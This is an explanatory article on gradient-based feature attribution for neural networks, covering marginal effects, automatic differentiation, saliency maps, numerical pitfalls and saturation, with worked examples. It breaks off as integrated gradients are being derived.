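# Feature attribution by automatic differentiation, and why the gradients may not be interpretable

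## Marginal effects and how automatic differentiation computes them

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input, or feature, mattered to the output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review or the columns of a medical record. Many of these methods start from the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

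This derivative is easy to compute for neural networks. Engineers use derivatives to adjust a network's weights during training, so every deep-learning library already includes automatic differentiation, a procedure that computes the derivatives of long programs. Computing derivatives with respect to the inputs instead of the weights takes a line or two of code. Interpreting the results is harder. Derivatives are easy to interpret in linear regression, and the argument for using them to explain deep networks starts from that case.

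### From coefficients to marginal effects

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check in one's head. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from the sums x₁ and x₂ in two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The marginal effect of an input is the change in a model's prediction per unit change in that input, with the others held fixed. In a linear model, the marginal effect is the input's coefficient, so it is the same for every investor. One more euro in the first investment adds 1.05 to the prediction, and one more euro in the second adds 10, however much money is already there. The coefficients, plus an intercept if there is one, describe the model completely.

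*Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (2026), an introduction for statisticians, presents linear regression as a neural network with a single node, whose weights are the regression slopes and whose bias is the intercept. In a network with hidden layers, the weights no longer correspond to slopes. The network returns predictions but no estimate of each input's effect, and it usually has far more weights than inputs, so no single weight corresponds to x₁.

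In fact the correspondence weakens in a much older model. Logistic regression predicts a probability p. It forms a linear score, the logit, and passes it through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If βⱼ is the coefficient of input xⱼ, differentiating gives

∂p/∂xⱼ = βⱼ · p(1 − p)

The marginal effect on the probability is therefore the coefficient times a factor that depends on the current prediction. Suppose a model of disease risk has a coefficient of 0.1 per year of age. Risk then rises with age at 2.5 percentage points a year for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, about half a point a year at 95%, and about a tenth of a point a year at 99%.

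Anyone who differentiates such a model has to choose between the logit and the probability, and the choice can hide changes in a coefficient. *An interpretable neural network-based non-proportional odds model for ordinal regression* (2023) gives an example from real-estate data where the coefficient of a house's age falls to zero at the top of the outcome scale. This decline was not visible on the probability scale, because almost every marginal effect there is close to zero whatever its coefficient.

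Curves and interactions also make the effect depend on the point. If a model predicts x², the marginal effect of x is 2x; if it predicts x₁x₂, the marginal effect of x₁ is x₂. The general definition, for any differentiable model f, is simply the partial derivative at the input in question:

MEⱼ(x) = ∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x

"Marginal" here refers to a small change, as Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024) explain in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*. The vector of these derivatives for all inputs is the input gradient. (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, would rather use the change in prediction over a chosen finite step, the forward marginal effect.)

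A derivative at every point is a lot of numbers, so analysts usually report a summary. The average marginal effect is the mean over n observations:

AMEⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at each observation x⁽ⁱ⁾

The average marginal effect is a sensible summary for logistic regression. The sigmoid always increases, so without interactions or curved terms, a feature that raises one patient's risk raises every patient's risk, and only the size of the effect varies. The lecture slides *Marginal Effects*, from a course at LMU Munich, give this as the reason averages work for such models but can fail for flexible ones, where the sign may also vary. Arel-Bundock and colleagues warn that an average can be near zero even when every individual slope is large in magnitude.

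In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell the species *Iris versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*, by petal and sepal dimensions. Their nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful derivative, so they built a smooth approximation of it and took the derivative of the class probability at each flower. A *setosa* flower would look more like *versicolor* with larger petals, and a *virginica* flower would with smaller ones. Averaging the derivatives over both groups therefore cancels much of the effect of the petals, even though they were the most important features in the data.

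### The hope that derivatives can replace coefficients

*Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) proposes interpreting a model through its partial derivatives and ignoring its parameters, because only models with a simple structure have useful coefficients, while any differentiable model has partial derivatives. In linear regression, each coefficient equals the partial derivative with respect to its variable. In any differentiable model, if the derivative with respect to a variable is zero everywhere, the model does not use that variable, and if it is large everywhere, the variable matters.

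To test the idea, Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Each input recorded whether a given word occurred in the review. The network was right 85.4% of the time. Its derivatives, averaged over the test set, were plausible, with "excellent" (0.096) and "great" (0.091) at the positive end and "worst" (−0.160) and "waste" (−0.117) at the negative end. Hechtlinger then built a linear rule from those averages alone. It added up the averages for the words in a review and called the review positive if the sum exceeded zero. The rule agreed with the network on 24,907 of the 25,000 test reviews.

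This success is striking, but the case was an easy one. Hechtlinger thought the network had learned a nearly linear function despite its complexity, and the derivatives of such a function behave like coefficients almost by definition. Agreement on labels also tests only which side of zero a review falls on, not the size of any effect. A word either occurs in a review or does not, so the derivatives describe a fractional change that no real review can undergo.

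A second network in the same paper took word order into account, and its results were harder to interpret. In the phrase "ape was outstanding", "ape" had the largest gradient. Hechtlinger attributed this to the words that followed, since the network processed words in groups of three.

Hechtlinger reported finding no earlier use of input derivatives for interpretation, though Baehrens and colleagues had published one seven years before. More recently, Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, built three explanation methods on these derivatives and applied them to networks that predict nitric-oxide levels, the progress of Parkinson's disease and the remaining life of jet engines.

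### Four ways to obtain a derivative

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes automatic differentiation from three alternatives. One is to work out the derivative by hand and type it in, which is slow and error-prone.

Finite differences need only the ability to run the model twice. Nudge input j by a small step h, and divide the change in the prediction by h:

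∂f/∂xⱼ ≈ [f(x with xⱼ + h) − f(x)] / h

The step size h is hard to choose. A large step gives the average slope over an interval instead of the slope at the point, while a tiny step means subtracting two almost equal numbers, which loses most of their significant digits. The number of model runs also grows with the number of inputs, because each input needs its own run. These problems are minor with a dozen predictors, and the software of Arel-Bundock and colleagues computes slopes numerically so that it can handle more than a hundred classes of model. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so this method would need at least that many runs for a single image.

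Symbolic differentiation applies the rules of calculus to a formula and returns another formula. The result is exact but can be very long. Baydin and colleagues illustrate this with the recurrence lₙ₊₁ = 4lₙ(1 − lₙ), starting from l₁ = x. After three steps, even the simplified derivative is an eight-term polynomial with coefficients in the thousands. Symbolic differentiation also needs a closed-form formula, which a program with loops and branches may not have.

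Automatic differentiation applies the same rules of calculus to numbers, one operation at a time. Starting from x = 0.2, the program uses the rule above to compute l₂ = 0.64, l₃ = 0.9216 and l₄ ≈ 0.289. It can also compute each value's derivative with respect to x as it goes. It begins with 1 and multiplies at each step by the local slope, 4(1 − 2lₙ), which gives 1, 2.4, −2.688 and about 9.066. The last number is the derivative of l₄ at x = 0.2, which the program finds without writing out the polynomial.

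Automatic differentiation works for ordinary programs because a computer reduces every numerical calculation to elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, whose derivatives are known. The chain rule then combines these derivatives. This also works for programs with loops and branches, because each run performs a definite list of operations. The result is accurate to machine precision, and there is no step size to choose.

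### A network small enough to differentiate by hand

The same procedure applies to a neural network. The one below has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 when the input is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 when it is negative (the neuron is off). It has no derivative at zero.

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

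z = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂

p = sigmoid(z)

Here z is the logit and p is the probability. Forward mode computes derivatives along with values, as in the example above. To find the effect of x₁, we set the derivative of x₁ to 1 and that of x₂ to 0, then work down the list. The table shows this calculation at two inputs, where a₁ and a₂ are the quantities inside the ReLUs.

| Step | Value at (1, 1) | Derivative in x₁ at (1, 1) | Value at (2, 1.5) | Derivative in x₁ at (2, 1.5) |
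|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| a₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h₁ = ReLU(a₁) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(a₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| z = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂ | 1.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 1 |
| p = sigmoid(z) | 0.818 | 0.447 | 0.940 | 0.056 |

The marginal effect of x₁ on z falls from 3 to 1, although no weight has changed. At (1, 1), the neuron h₂ is off, so x₁ affects z only through h₁, with effect 1.5 × 2 = 3. At (2, 1.5), h₂ is also on and adds an effect of −2 × 1 = −2, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1.

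A separate run for x₂ gives −1.5 at (1, 1) and −3.5 at (2, 1.5). The gradient of z is therefore (3, −1.5) at the first input and (1, −3.5) at the second, so x₁ has the larger effect at the first and x₂ at the second. The average marginal effect of x₁ over the two inputs is 2, which differs from its effect at either input.

The gradient of the probability p changes from (0.447, −0.224) to (0.056, −0.198). The effect of x₁ on p drops about eightfold. The ReLU accounts for roughly a factor of three, and the flattening of the sigmoid accounts for a factor of 2.6.

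The regression analogy still holds within each region of the input space where the same hidden neurons are on. Where h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the network computes exactly z = 3x₁ − 1.5x₂. Where both are on, it computes z = x₁ − 3.5x₂ + 6. Each region has its own linear model, and the gradient at a point gives the coefficients for the region containing that point. The regions can be listed when there are two hidden neurons, but a network with thousands of ReLUs can have too many to inspect.

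### Why one backward pass is enough

Forward mode needs a separate run for every input, while reverse mode computes all the derivatives of one output at once. Reverse mode first runs the network normally and stores the intermediate values. Then it works backward from the output z, computing how much z would change if each quantity changed slightly.

At (2, 1.5), one backward pass computes the whole gradient, starting from the derivative of z with respect to itself, which is 1. The derivatives of z with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 1.5 and −2. Both ReLUs are on, so the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are also 1.5 and −2. The input x₁ enters a₁ with weight 2 and a₂ with weight 1, so its derivative is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−2) = 1. The input x₂ enters with weights −1 and 1, so its derivative is −1 × 1.5 + 1 × (−2) = −3.5.

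The backward pass saves computation by reusing intermediate results across inputs. The figure of −2 for h₂ was used for both x₁ and x₂, and could have been used for a million pixels. The backward pass handles each operation in the prediction once, multiplying by a local slope and adding the product to a running total. More inputs make the prediction longer, and the backward pass grows only in proportion.

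Baydin and colleagues report that, for each output, reverse mode is guaranteed to take less than 6 times as much computation as the function itself, and usually takes 2 or 3 times as much in practice. Forward mode takes a similar multiple for each input. When they timed the methods on a benchmark function from thermodynamics with 50 variables, finite differences took 28.6 times as long to compute the gradient as the function took to evaluate, forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and reverse mode took 1.96 times as long. With a single variable, the order reversed and finite differences were the fastest.

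Reverse mode is fast but uses more memory, since it has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. Forward mode needs only constant memory, as *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) points out, but its running time scales with the number of inputs. Reverse mode is clearly better for networks with many inputs and one output of interest.

Backpropagation, the algorithm behind nearly all neural-network training, is reverse mode with the training error as the output and the weights as the inputs. Gradient methods explain a prediction by running the backward pass from the prediction, instead of the error, to the features. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), these methods are the fastest way to interpret a network because they reuse the training machinery.

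### Saliency maps and gradient × input

The best-known use of the input gradient comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They too began with the linear case. If a network's score for a class were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is no such sum, but close to a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

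S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

A saliency map is the absolute value of w, drawn as an image. For colour pictures they took the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. They differentiated the class score before its conversion into a probability. (When searching for images that typify a class, they had found that a network can raise one class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the others.)

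To show that the maps contained real information, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. The maps came from a network trained only on image labels, not object positions. All five of their guesses missed the true box for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on positions. The gradient therefore carries information about where an object is, but the contest could not test whether it also describes how the network reached its answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a recent account of these methods, notes that the maps can also look quite noisy.

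Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a saliency map cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient × input keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

attributionⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of what the feature contributes compared with setting it to zero. In the investment model, suppose someone puts 1,000 euros into the first investment and 50 into the second. The gradient is still (1.05, 10), which ranks the second investment far ahead. Gradient × input gives 1,050 and 500, which ranks the first ahead because most of the final capital comes from it. The product is useful for finding out where the money came from, but an investor deciding where to put one more euro needs the gradient.

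In that model the products add up to the prediction, but in the two-neuron network they may not. At (1, 1) the products for z are 3 and −1.5, which add up to z = 1.5. At (2, 1.5) they are 2 and −5.25, which add up to −3.25, although z is 2.75. The missing 6 comes from the constant −3 inside h₂, which belongs to neither feature. Some researchers reserve the word "attribution" for scores that add up to the output, at least approximately. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) distinguishes attributions from plain gradients for this reason. Integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a reference input, meet this stricter definition. In the looser, more common sense, a feature attribution is any score for each input that is meant to show how much that input mattered.

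In statistics, and in the definitions above, the marginal effect is the derivative. Some interpretability papers use the term differently. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the derivative "sensitivity" and keeps "marginal effect" for scores such as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues likewise use the term for an effect relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features.

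### Faithful, stable and readable

Any differentiable model has these derivatives, but Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, caution that they "do not necessarily yield interpretable results". Their own remedy is to constrain the network. NIMO is a linear model whose coefficients a neural network rescales from case to case:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼ · βⱼ · (1 + gⱼ(all features except xⱼ))

Each feature has mean zero, and every gⱼ is zero at that mean, so the marginal effect of feature j is exactly βⱼ for the average case.

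The marginal effect can be very different away from the mean. One of their test problems uses the function y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)), plus noise and an irrelevant third feature. At the mean, the marginal effect of x₂ is −3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, differentiating by hand gives about +29.7. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader about what x₂ does.

Correctness is therefore only part of what people want from an explanation. Xu and colleagues object to explanations added after training because nothing guarantees their fidelity and because they change with the method's settings. They also want effects to be intelligible, which makes three separate demands.

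An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves for the question asked. In the two-neuron network at (2, 1.5), a derivative of 1 for x₁ is faithful for a question about tiny changes, but not for one about moving x₁ back to 1, which lowers z by 2, not 1.

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same under changes that should not matter. The usual example is a different random seed for a network's starting weights. If two training runs on the same data produce equally accurate networks with opposite gradients, an analyst who sees only one network may mistake an effect of the seed for a fact about the data.

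An explanation is readable if a person can correctly infer from it what the model does. Readers can easily interpret "excellent" at the top of a list of positive words, but to interpret "ape" there, they need a note about how the network groups its words.

A coefficient in a simple linear regression can meet all three demands. It gives the exact change in the prediction for a step of any size, least squares has a single solution as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, and "ten euros more per euro invested" is easy to understand. In a deep network, each demand needs its own evidence. A saliency map that traced the outline of the dog in every photograph would be easy to understand and might stay the same however often the network was retrained, but it could still be wrong about which pixels the network used.

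## When the computed derivative is the true derivative

When a gradient looks strange, the software may be causing it, so it makes sense to rule that out before looking for a cause in the network or the explanation method.

Automatic differentiation works on a program, and two programs that return the same value for every input can have different computed derivatives. In *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) note that the result also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which operations the tool treats as elementary. If a program calls sin(x) and the tool treats sine as elementary, the tool applies the textbook rule and returns cos(x). If the tool instead differentiates the code inside the sine routine, and that code looks up its results in a table of stored values, the computed derivative is zero almost everywhere, however accurate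 the values are, because the table makes the function piecewise constant, with small jumps.

Hückelheim and colleagues sort such surprises into four groups. The mathematical function itself may have an unhelpful derivative. The chosen level of abstraction may have a different derivative from the function, as with the sine table. The branch of the program that runs may have a different derivative from the neighboring branches. Finally, the arithmetic may be too inexact. In the first case, the software is working correctly, so repairing it will not help.

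### Kinks, branches and ties

ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the popular libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0 there. This convention can go wrong when a program combines several ReLUs. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If s is the slope that the software uses for ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives, at x = 0:

s · 1 − s · (−1) = 2s

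The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true derivative at 0 is 1. Automatic differentiation computes 2s, where s is the value assigned to the derivative of ReLU at 0. With the usual s = 0, the computed derivative is 0. Choosing s = ½ gives the correct answer here, but no single value of s works for every program. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x)) also equals x, but its computed derivative at 0 is 2s², which is ½ when s = ½.

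A branch can cause the same error in a function with no kink at all. Hückelheim and colleagues give the example of a program for the identity function with a special case:

if x = 0, return 0; otherwise, return x

At x = 0, the program runs a line that does not contain x, so the computed derivative is 0. If the special case returns sin(x) instead, the program returns the same values and has the correct derivative, because cos(0) = 1. A branch is therefore harmless as long as its derivative agrees with the other branch's. Programmers write special cases like this for speed. For example, linear-algebra libraries often take a shortcut when a factor is 0 or 1.

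Many image networks have a similar problem with ties because they use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) compares two ways to differentiate the maximum of four equal values. One returns (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the four values were pixels, the first gradient would credit one pixel and the second would credit all four, even though the function is the same. Such ties are common because many images contain uniform areas.

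At some inputs, the true derivative does not exist. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the input (0, 0) puts the first hidden neuron exactly at its kink and leaves the second one off. The software returns a gradient of (0, 0), which suggests that neither input matters, but a small increase in x₁ raises the logit by 3 per unit, while a small decrease leaves it unchanged. An all-zero input can be an ordinary one, such as a black image.

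*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) describes a tool that also returns gradients for nearby branches that the program did not take. For the network above, it would return both (0, 0) and (3, −1.5). But the number of branch combinations can double with each nearby kink, so twenty kinks can produce more than a million gradients. The tool is meant for optimisation, and a deep network with thousands of ReLUs could easily have too many combinations for it to handle.

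### Why "measure zero" is not enough

The usual defence of automatic differentiation is that kinks have measure zero. In one dimension, this means that they have no total length, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of landing on one. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, show that this argument has a gap. Let

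f(x) = ½ and g(y) = ReLU(y − ½) + ½

The function g has a single kink, at y = ½, and f(x) = ½ for every x. Applying the chain rule to g(f(x)) therefore always requires the slope of g at that kink.

In this example the computed derivative is still correct, because f has slope 0, and 0 times any finite value chosen by convention is 0. But the square root has infinite slope at zero, and Lee and colleagues found that PyTorch and TensorFlow returned infinity there. For the program √(x · 0), which always returns 0, the software multiplied 0 by infinity and got "not a number" for every x.

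Lee and colleagues also constructed two continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on a set of total length ½. Proving that automatic differentiation gives the true derivative almost everywhere therefore requires a stronger assumption than that each function in the program is differentiable almost everywhere.

Lee and colleagues assume that the function is piecewise analytic. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, exponential or sine, has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series near each point. A piecewise analytic function divides the input space into pieces, with boundaries defined by analytic functions, and follows one analytic formula on each piece. Differentiating each piece's formula, and using the result even at the piece's edge, gives what they call an intensional derivative. ReLU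 has many intensional derivatives, because the point zero can be treated as its own piece with the formula c·x. This formula equals 0 there for any c, so the slope at that point can be any number c.

Lee and colleagues prove that intensional derivatives always obey the chain rule and equal the ordinary derivative except on a set of measure zero. They also prove that automatic differentiation computes an intensional derivative of the whole program if it uses one for each elementary operation. The computed derivative is then correct for almost every real input, even in programs with branches. The theorem allows exceptions such as the error in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at zero. It does not cover the infinite slope of the square root, which violates its condition. All the elementary functions in practical use that Lee and colleagues knew of were piecewise analytic.

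*Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) extends these guarantees with another justification, based on sets of generalised gradients that obey the chain rule. *TorchLean* (2026) also extends them, using the proof checker Lean to prove correctness for each elementary operation and then combining the proofs along the network. It leaves open the separate, harder question of whether the conventions at kinks give valid generalised derivatives.

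### Numbers that a computer can store

A theorem that automatic differentiation is correct at almost every real input still allows it to be wrong at every input a computer can represent. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and any finite set has measure zero.

*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives a program whose computed slope is wrong at every number the machine can store. The program places a copy of the ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) trick at each of these numbers. It computes x plus a constant, so its true slope is 1, but the programmer can make the computed slope wrong by any amount.

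The computed derivative is much more reliable in realistic networks. Lee, Park and Aiken studied derivatives with respect to a network's weights and biases, and proved that if every neuron has its own adjustable bias, the computed derivative is correct wherever the true one exists. When a neuron is exactly at its kink, a small change in its bias moves it to one side or the other. If the output responded to that neuron, the slopes on the two sides would differ and the network would have no derivative there. So wherever the derivative exists, the output does not respond to the neuron, and the software multiplies the arbitrary slope it assigned at the kink by zero.

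Points with no derivative are also rare. Their share of all possible parameter settings is at most the number of kinks in the network's activation functions divided by the number of values the machine can store. For a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 1 in 4,300. With 16-bit numbers there are only 65,536 values, so the bound for the same network is greater than 1 and tells us nothing about how rare these points are.

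However, feature attribution needs derivatives with respect to the inputs, and the proof does not carry over to them because the biases are then fixed. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a small network with both biases at zero, and automatic differentiation computes the wrong input gradient for it at x = 0. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover max pooling.

### Rounding and overflow

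Johnson, Maxfield and colleagues (2023), in *Software-based Automatic Differentiation is Flawed*, give a simple example of a rounding error. The function (x² − 4)/(x − 2) equals x + 2 everywhere except at x = 2, so its slope is 1. At x = 2 + γ, the quotient rule gives

(4 + 2γ)/γ − (4γ + γ²)/γ² = 1

If γ is tiny, the computer rounds 4 + γ² to 4. The second fraction becomes 4γ/γ², and the result is 2. PyTorch and TensorFlow both returned this wrong answer.

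Programmers often add a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this can make the computed derivative much less accurate. The function (x² − 4)/(x − 2) simplifies to x + 2, which has a slope of 1. With 10⁻⁸ added to the denominator, the computed slope at x = 2 was about 400 million. Johnson and colleagues blame the software's inability to simplify expressions before evaluating them. A programmer who writes the function as x + 2 avoids the problem.

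Overflow is usually easier to notice. The derivative of log(eˣ − 1) is eˣ/(eˣ − 1), which is almost exactly 1 at x = 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store, so a direct calculation divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number".

*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that, in finite precision, for almost any choice of outputs and input gradients, some network returns exactly those outputs while automatic differentiation returns exactly those gradients. A network could therefore do its task perfectly and have a computed gradient of zero at every input. The proof constructs such networks and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them, but a developer who wanted to make gradient explanations uninformative could try to build one.

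### How often the software is to blame

Boustany measured how much these details matter in ordinary image classifiers, though for the weight gradients used in training. In a small handwritten-digit network using 32-bit arithmetic, switching between two implementations of max pooling changed the gradient every time. About 98.8% of the differences were within normal rounding error, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The rest peaked around 10⁻³.

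In a larger network, VGG11, the two implementations differed by more than a threshold for rounding error in none of the batches of training images at 64-bit precision, 47% at 32-bit and all of them at 16-bit. Even so, realistic choices of implementation had no effect on test accuracy. An earlier claim was that the slope chosen for ReLU at zero strongly affects training, but Boustany notes that a 2023 erratum reported a much smaller effect.

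Input gradients pass through the same layers, so software errors are probably a minor concern for them too, at least in 32-bit arithmetic and away from exact ties. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as GELU, avoid the kinks of ReLU. Computed gradients are more suspect in low-precision models, for inputs with many zeros or identical values, and in code with hand-written special cases.

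A few checks catch most of these errors. An analyst can repeat the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, move the input slightly, or compare the gradient with a finite difference. Comparing forward mode with reverse mode is less useful, because both give the same wrong answer at a kink or a special branch. PyTorch's built-in test uses finite differences at random inputs, so it would almost certainly miss a special case at exactly zero.

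### A correct derivative that misleads

Sometimes every check of the software succeeds and the derivative is still misleading. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues give the example of a signal cos(ωt) and its average from time 0 to time T:

L(ω) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ cos(ωt) dt = sin(ωT)/(ωT)

Over a long period the peaks and troughs cancel, so the average tends to zero whatever the frequency ω. One would expect the frequency to have almost no effect on it. But the derivative is

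dL/dω = cos(ωT)/ω − sin(ωT)/(ω²T)

As T grows, the second term approaches 0 and the first keeps oscillating between −1/ω and 1/ω. At ω = 1 and T = 200π (100 full cycles), the average is exactly 0 and the derivative is 1. Half a cycle later, the average is again 0 but the derivative is −1.

A finite difference with a step of 0.1 in ω gives a wrong estimate of the derivative, although it is the answer most people would expect. L has become a very fine ripple in ω, with a height of about 0.0016 and a new peak every 0.01, so the step jumps over ten peaks. The two averages are each at most about 0.0016 in size, so the estimated slope cannot exceed about 0.03, and it shrinks towards zero as T grows.

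Hückelheim and colleagues note that engineers meet the same problem in simulations of airflow, where small oscillations can distort the derivatives of average drag or fuel consumption. Both numbers are correct. The derivative describes the effect of a change in frequency much smaller than 0.01, and the finite difference describes the effect of a change of 0.1, called the forward marginal effect. Someone deciding whether to raise the frequency by 0.1 needs the finite difference, and computing the derivative more accurately would not help. For ordinary networks, this mismatch between the derivative and the reader's question is a bigger problem than errors in automatic differentiation.

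## Why an exact derivative can misstate a feature's importance

A derivative can mislead even when the model is tiny and the arithmetic is exact. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0, but the derivative is 0, which suggests that x does not matter. Gradient × input has the same problem, since 2 × 0 = 0.

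This flattening is called saturation, and it also happens in smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the example 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

Image classifiers saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened photographs from black, using ones that a network classified correctly. The score for the correct class rose while the image was still dim, then levelled off. The gradient at full brightness therefore measures the score's sensitivity after most of the rise has already happened.

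### Finite steps, units and interactions

Saturation is one case of a more general problem, which is that a derivative describes only very small changes. The words in Hechtlinger's film reviews, for example, were either present or absent. Suppose d is 1 if a review contains a certain word and 0 if it does not, and a model predicts the probability of a positive review as

p = sigmoid(−2 + 4d)

Adding the word raises p from 0.12 to 0.88, a change of about 0.76. The derivative is 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.42 at both d = 0 and d = 1. Anyone who reads this derivative as the word's effect will underestimate that effect by almost half.

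A derivative also depends on the units of its feature. Suppose a model's predicted house price falls by 20 euros for every metre between the house and the nearest station, and rises by 15,000 euros for every extra room. The number of rooms has by far the larger derivative in absolute value. If the analyst records distance in kilometres instead, its derivative becomes −20,000 and distance ranks above the number of rooms, although every prediction is the same as before.

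Gradient × input removes this dependence on the size of the unit, because 2,000 metres times −20 equals 2 kilometres times −20,000. The score still depends on where the scale has its zero. If predicted ice-cream sales rise by 3 per degree, a day at 20 °C gets a score of 60 in Celsius and about 879 in kelvins. Measuring from a reference temperature solves this. If the reference is 15 °C, the temperature contributes 5 × 3 = 15 on either scale.

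A derivative measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, so it can misstate importance when inputs interact. If a model predicts revenue as price times quantity, the derivative for each input is the value of the other. At a price of 2 and a quantity of 100, the gradient is (100, 2). Gradient × input then assigns 200 to each input. The total is 400 for a prediction of 200, because the method counts the whole interaction twice. At (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, although raising both inputs to 1 would raise the prediction.

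### Sensitivity, contribution and cause

In these examples the derivative correctly measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the input, but not how much the input contributes to the prediction. Suppose that the one-ReLU network predicts a crop's yield, as a share of the maximum, from the amount of fertiliser x. For a farmer who uses 2 units and wonders whether to add a little more, the derivative of 0 is the right measure. To find out how much of the predicted yield is due to the fertiliser, the farmer needs the difference between the predictions for 2 units and for none, which is 1.

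Both numbers may differ from the effect of fertiliser on a real field. If farmers with good soil also buy more fertiliser, the model may have learned to use fertiliser as a sign of good soil. The derivative is still the exact effect of changing the model's input on its output, but changing the amount on the field could have a different effect.

Sarpong and Commey report that researchers confuse these questions in applied papers. One mistake is to assume that a contribution of φ means one more unit of the feature will change the prediction by φ. In the fertiliser example, the contribution is 1, but one more unit does not change the prediction. Another mistake is to treat the highest-scoring feature as the most important one for the phenomenon itself. That conclusion requires a causal model of the world as well as a predictive one.

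### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to measure a feature's contribution and to satisfy a condition they call sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient fails this condition in the one-ReLU network. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so the steep part counts as well as the flat part.

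Let x′ be the baseline. The straight line from x′ to x consists of the points

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the prediction changes along this line at the rate

d/dα f(γ(α)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at γ(α)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives one term per feature, and these terms are the integrated gradients:

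IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, evaluated along γ(α)

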